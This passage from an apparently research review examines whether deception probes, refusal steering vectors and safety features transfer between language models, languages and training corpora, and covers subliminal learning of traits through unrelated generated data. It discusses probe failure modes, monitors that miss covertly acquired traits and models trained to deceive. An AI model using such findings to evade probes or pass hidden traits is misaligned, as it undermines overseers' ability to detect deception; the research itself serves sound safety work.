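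Randomly paired features scored below 0.04, but this is a weak baseline because picking the most correlated pairs would raise the score even for unrelated models. Some of the mismatch must also come from the SAEs, which find different features when retrained with another seed.

Both studies compared models of the same family. Chen's pairs also share their training data and tokenizer, so the studies show that features can carry over between model sizes, but not that they can carry over between training corpora. The best evidence for an easily computed map between families is still Murphy and Brostow's rotation, which moved the directions for thousands of ordinary words between models. These words are common in every large corpus, and most have nothing to do with safety.

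### Truth and deception probes

A deception feature can transfer between models only if each model has one. Researchers test this with probes, which they usually score by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

Even within one model, different kinds of falsehood can have different directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie scored only about 0.28 on the five types. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset. The model therefore has directions that cover them all, but a researcher with a narrow training set would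 not have found one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as a range of truth directions, from general to specific, instead of a single universal one.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing from good data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares probes trained only on honest answers with probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive answers. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest answers cannot learn to tell the two apart. At the final layer, the honest-only probes scored near zero and the mixed-data probes scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded deception. The near-zero score suggests that the honest-only probes had learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. Moving such a probe to another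 model would probably carry the mistake over.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the most encouraging transfer between families, in a small study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to that model's activations on those prompts. The resulting 48 numbers mean roughly the same thing in every model, so there was no need to fit a map between models. A probe trained on one model's numbers scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the others, averaging 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game.

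Much of this transfer may come from prompt length, because the instructions to lie were longer than the honest questions. When Nyoma repeated the test with filler added to the honest questions, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so we can't tell whether the original result or the control is misleading. The experiment also used only 24 facts, and every lie followed an instruction to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies might miss a model that deceives without being told to.

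### Truthfulness within a model family

The evidence is much stronger for models that descend from one base. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the output of each attention head to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. The model was given a text or an image that contained the answer. They used each probe's accuracy as the head's truth score. A base model's scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of versions that developers had further trained to process images. The correlation within the Vicuna family was still 0.51 to 0.64 when the team used different datasets for the two models. It was only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

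The last comparison is weaker evidence against universality than it seems, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Two models could have equally truthful heads in a different order and still show little correlation. But Usama and Chang's correctness probe also suggests that little transfers between families, since it beat guessing by only about three percentage points in other models.

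The weights suggest that descendants inherit their attention heads from the base model. By Choi's measure, the heads of Vicuna and its image-reading descendants differed by about 0.03 on average, compared with 1.01 for Vicuna and Mistral. Choi's team used a base model's truth scores to amplify the most truthful heads in its descendants, and this reduced hallucination about as well as using the descendants' own scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also transfer from base models to distilled ones. Developers can therefore expect many probes to keep working after further training of the same base model, whether or not the universality hypothesis is true, but inheritance gives them no reason to expect the same when they train a new base model.

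### Safety features across languages

Comparing languages within one model is another way to check whether a safety feature represents a general concept. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) gave harmful questions in eight languages to chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. At every layer, it used an SAE to find the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a safe one.

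In all three models, the early layers contained almost no information about whether the response would be harmful, and the strongest features were mostly in the late layers. But in most languages, the features for harmful responses peaked at an earlier layer than those for safe responses in Llama and Qwen, and at a later layer in Gemma.

The researchers measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of top features they share by the number that are top features in either language. This overlap was below 0.1 in the early layers of every model and rose in the middle layers. In the late layers, it depended on the model and the languages. Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.515 for harmful responses in Qwen, while English's overlap with any other language never exceeded 0.125 in Qwen, 0.042 in Gemma or 0.033 in Llama.

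Because each list has only five features, small changes in the ranking can change the overlap considerably. The researchers trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen but used published ones of a different type for Gemma, so Gemma's differences may partly reflect its SAEs.

English also looks less isolated in steering experiments. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) calculated one vector that strengthens refusal from English prompts and another from Arabic prompts. In Yi-6B-Chat, the English vector raised refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%, while the Arabic vector raised them only to 50.9%. A steering vector can combine many features, so the same vector may work in two languages even if their top five features differ.

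Similar interventions can have different side effects in different models, so a test on one model may miss a side effect that occurs in another. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced some of the Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, harmful responses fell slightly in all three models. Llama continued to answer in Vietnamese, but the share of Qwen's lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The size of this side effect varied with how similar the Vietnamese and Chinese features were in each model.

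Transfer is also difficult when safety features peak in layers where the models match less well. Gemma 2 2B and 9B matched best around layer 19 of the 9B model, but safety features in the chat version of the 9B model peaked between layers 28 and 40. If other pairs are similar, researchers may have to choose between layers that match well and layers with a strong safety signal.

### Strengthening refusal with another model's vector

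Most of the evidence that models act on safety features comes from experiments within one model. Abu Shairah and colleagues averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones. They then changed the model's weights permanently so that its layers add more of this direction to the residual stream. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, the new matrix is

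$$W'=W+\alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{\top}$$

where $\hat s$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar w$ is the average row of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Refusals of harmful requests increased in all nine of the ordinary chat models they tested. In Yi-6B-Chat they rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 99.6% to 97.7%.

The team also swapped vectors between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

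| Model | Unmodified | With its own vector | With the other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

Both models became safer with the other's vector, and the smaller model improved more than it did with its own. This is surprising because two models' axes usually differ, yet the team used the vectors unchanged instead of fitting a map between the models. They could do this because the two models' activations are the same size. If the axes do agree, the most likely reason is some shared ancestry between the two Qwen models. The team did not report the effect of a random vector of the same length, so we can't rule out that any change of that size to the weights would have produced part of the improvement. One pair of models from one family is very little evidence about unrelated models.

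Deception looks harder to control than refusal. Nyoma added Qwen2.5-1.5B's own deception direction to the model's honest answers and subtracted it from its lies. Across eight facts, adding the direction never produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it never restored the truth. At high strength, the model produced incoherent fiction. A probe could use the direction to detect deception, but steering with it failed even in the model it came from.

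It is also unclear how much effort transfer would save. Abu Shairah's team needed only 50 pairs of prompts to find the refusal direction in a new model, and in Qwen2.5-3B a single pair raised refusals from 89.8% to 99.1%. The same procedure worked in many models even though each had its own vector, so for refusal, researchers can repeat the procedure in each new model.

Transfer would be most valuable for behaviours that researchers cannot produce on demand, such as deception that a model has learned to hide. But a transferred probe is also hardest to check on these behaviours. A partial solution would be to train a model to deceive in a known way, then have researchers apply the probe without being told which answers are lies.

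### Changes in training data

Future models will differ from current ones in both their pretraining text and the later training that turns them into assistants. The later training alone can change safety features. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the direction for sycophantic lies is closer to the other truth directions in base models than in their chat versions. A probe that detects both sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in a base model could therefore miss the sycophantic lies in the chat version.

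Developers may also remove harmful material from the pretraining corpus. A feature may survive if other text carries the same information, as the circle of months did. If no other text does, the feature may disappear, as separable remainders did when Fu and colleagues redrew every number at random. If a developer removed stories about villains, a model might still learn about malicious characters from news reports, history or court records, and its direction for malice could stay much the same. A broader filter might leave the model with a weaker direction, or with separate directions for fraud, cruelty and manipulation.

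To test this, an experimenter could train models from several seeds on each corpus and check whether a probe transfers less well between the two groups than within them. The experimenter would also need a third group, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, since a smaller corpus could change the features by itself.

Pierucci and colleagues raise a more general objection. Monitoring relies on categories people can specify, such as deception or power-seeking, but a model may also act on distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers might be able to locate such a feature, change it and measure the effects without being able to explain what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues argue from the mathematics of finite descriptions that far more distinctions are possible than people can describe, but they acknowledge that only experiments can show whether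 trained models use any that people cannot describe. A library of transferred safety probes might therefore be incomplete even if every probe in it works.

### Subliminal learning

Removing all mention of a trait from the training data may not keep a model from acquiring it if another model wrote some of that data. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a trait, such as a love of owls, writes text unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that text acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original set-up, by Cloud and colleagues, in which the teacher continued sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Students trained only on the numbers sometimes began to name the teacher's favourite animal as their own.

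Cloud's team found no such transfer between independently initialised models, and their mathematical analysis attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If teacher and student start with the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even when the outputs have no obvious connection to the trait. This suggested that the links between animals and numbers arose by chance in one set of weights and would not be shared by other models.

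Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found support for this explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the links depended on meaning.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights are not necessary. They trained students on numbers from teachers that differed from the students in controlled ways, and control students on numbers from teachers without a preference for the target animal. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

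| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
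| OLMo | corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model, but it was detectable in every condition, including between Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo, sharing a corpus increased transfer at least as much as sharing starting weights. The hidden signal therefore depends mostly on the particular model, though a small part of it also transfers to other models.

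Part of the signal is just how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Frequencies could in principle also carry a preference between different models, if both link the preferred animal to some of the same numbers.

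Preferences passed between models more easily when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its text. With this method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the method also let the student learn directly from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the researchers removed those names from a restricted version of the training, the transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million almost disappeared. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be imitation of animal words, not evidence of shared hidden structure.

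While preparing these experiments, Tang's team discovered that some public Pythia models were supposed to have different starting weights but did not, so the team had to retrain two models. Studies that used the public versions to measure variation between seeds could have underestimated it.

Subliminal learning matters for the safety argument because it can make models alike through copying. If several developers train on the outputs of one popular model, their models could acquire the same trait, and a probe might then work on all of them even though they didn't converge independently. The experiments so far mostly involve small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show how often this happens with dangerous traits.

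A model that copies another's behaviour does not necessarily copy the mechanism behind it. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a preference for cats by steering and others by an instruction. Students of both kinds of teacher came to prefer cats. In students of steered teachers, training had added something close to the original steering vector, at the same layer where the teacher had been steered. In students of instructed teachers, no layer showed a comparable match. A monitor for that vector would have detected the first kind of student and missed the second, although both had the same base model and the same preference.
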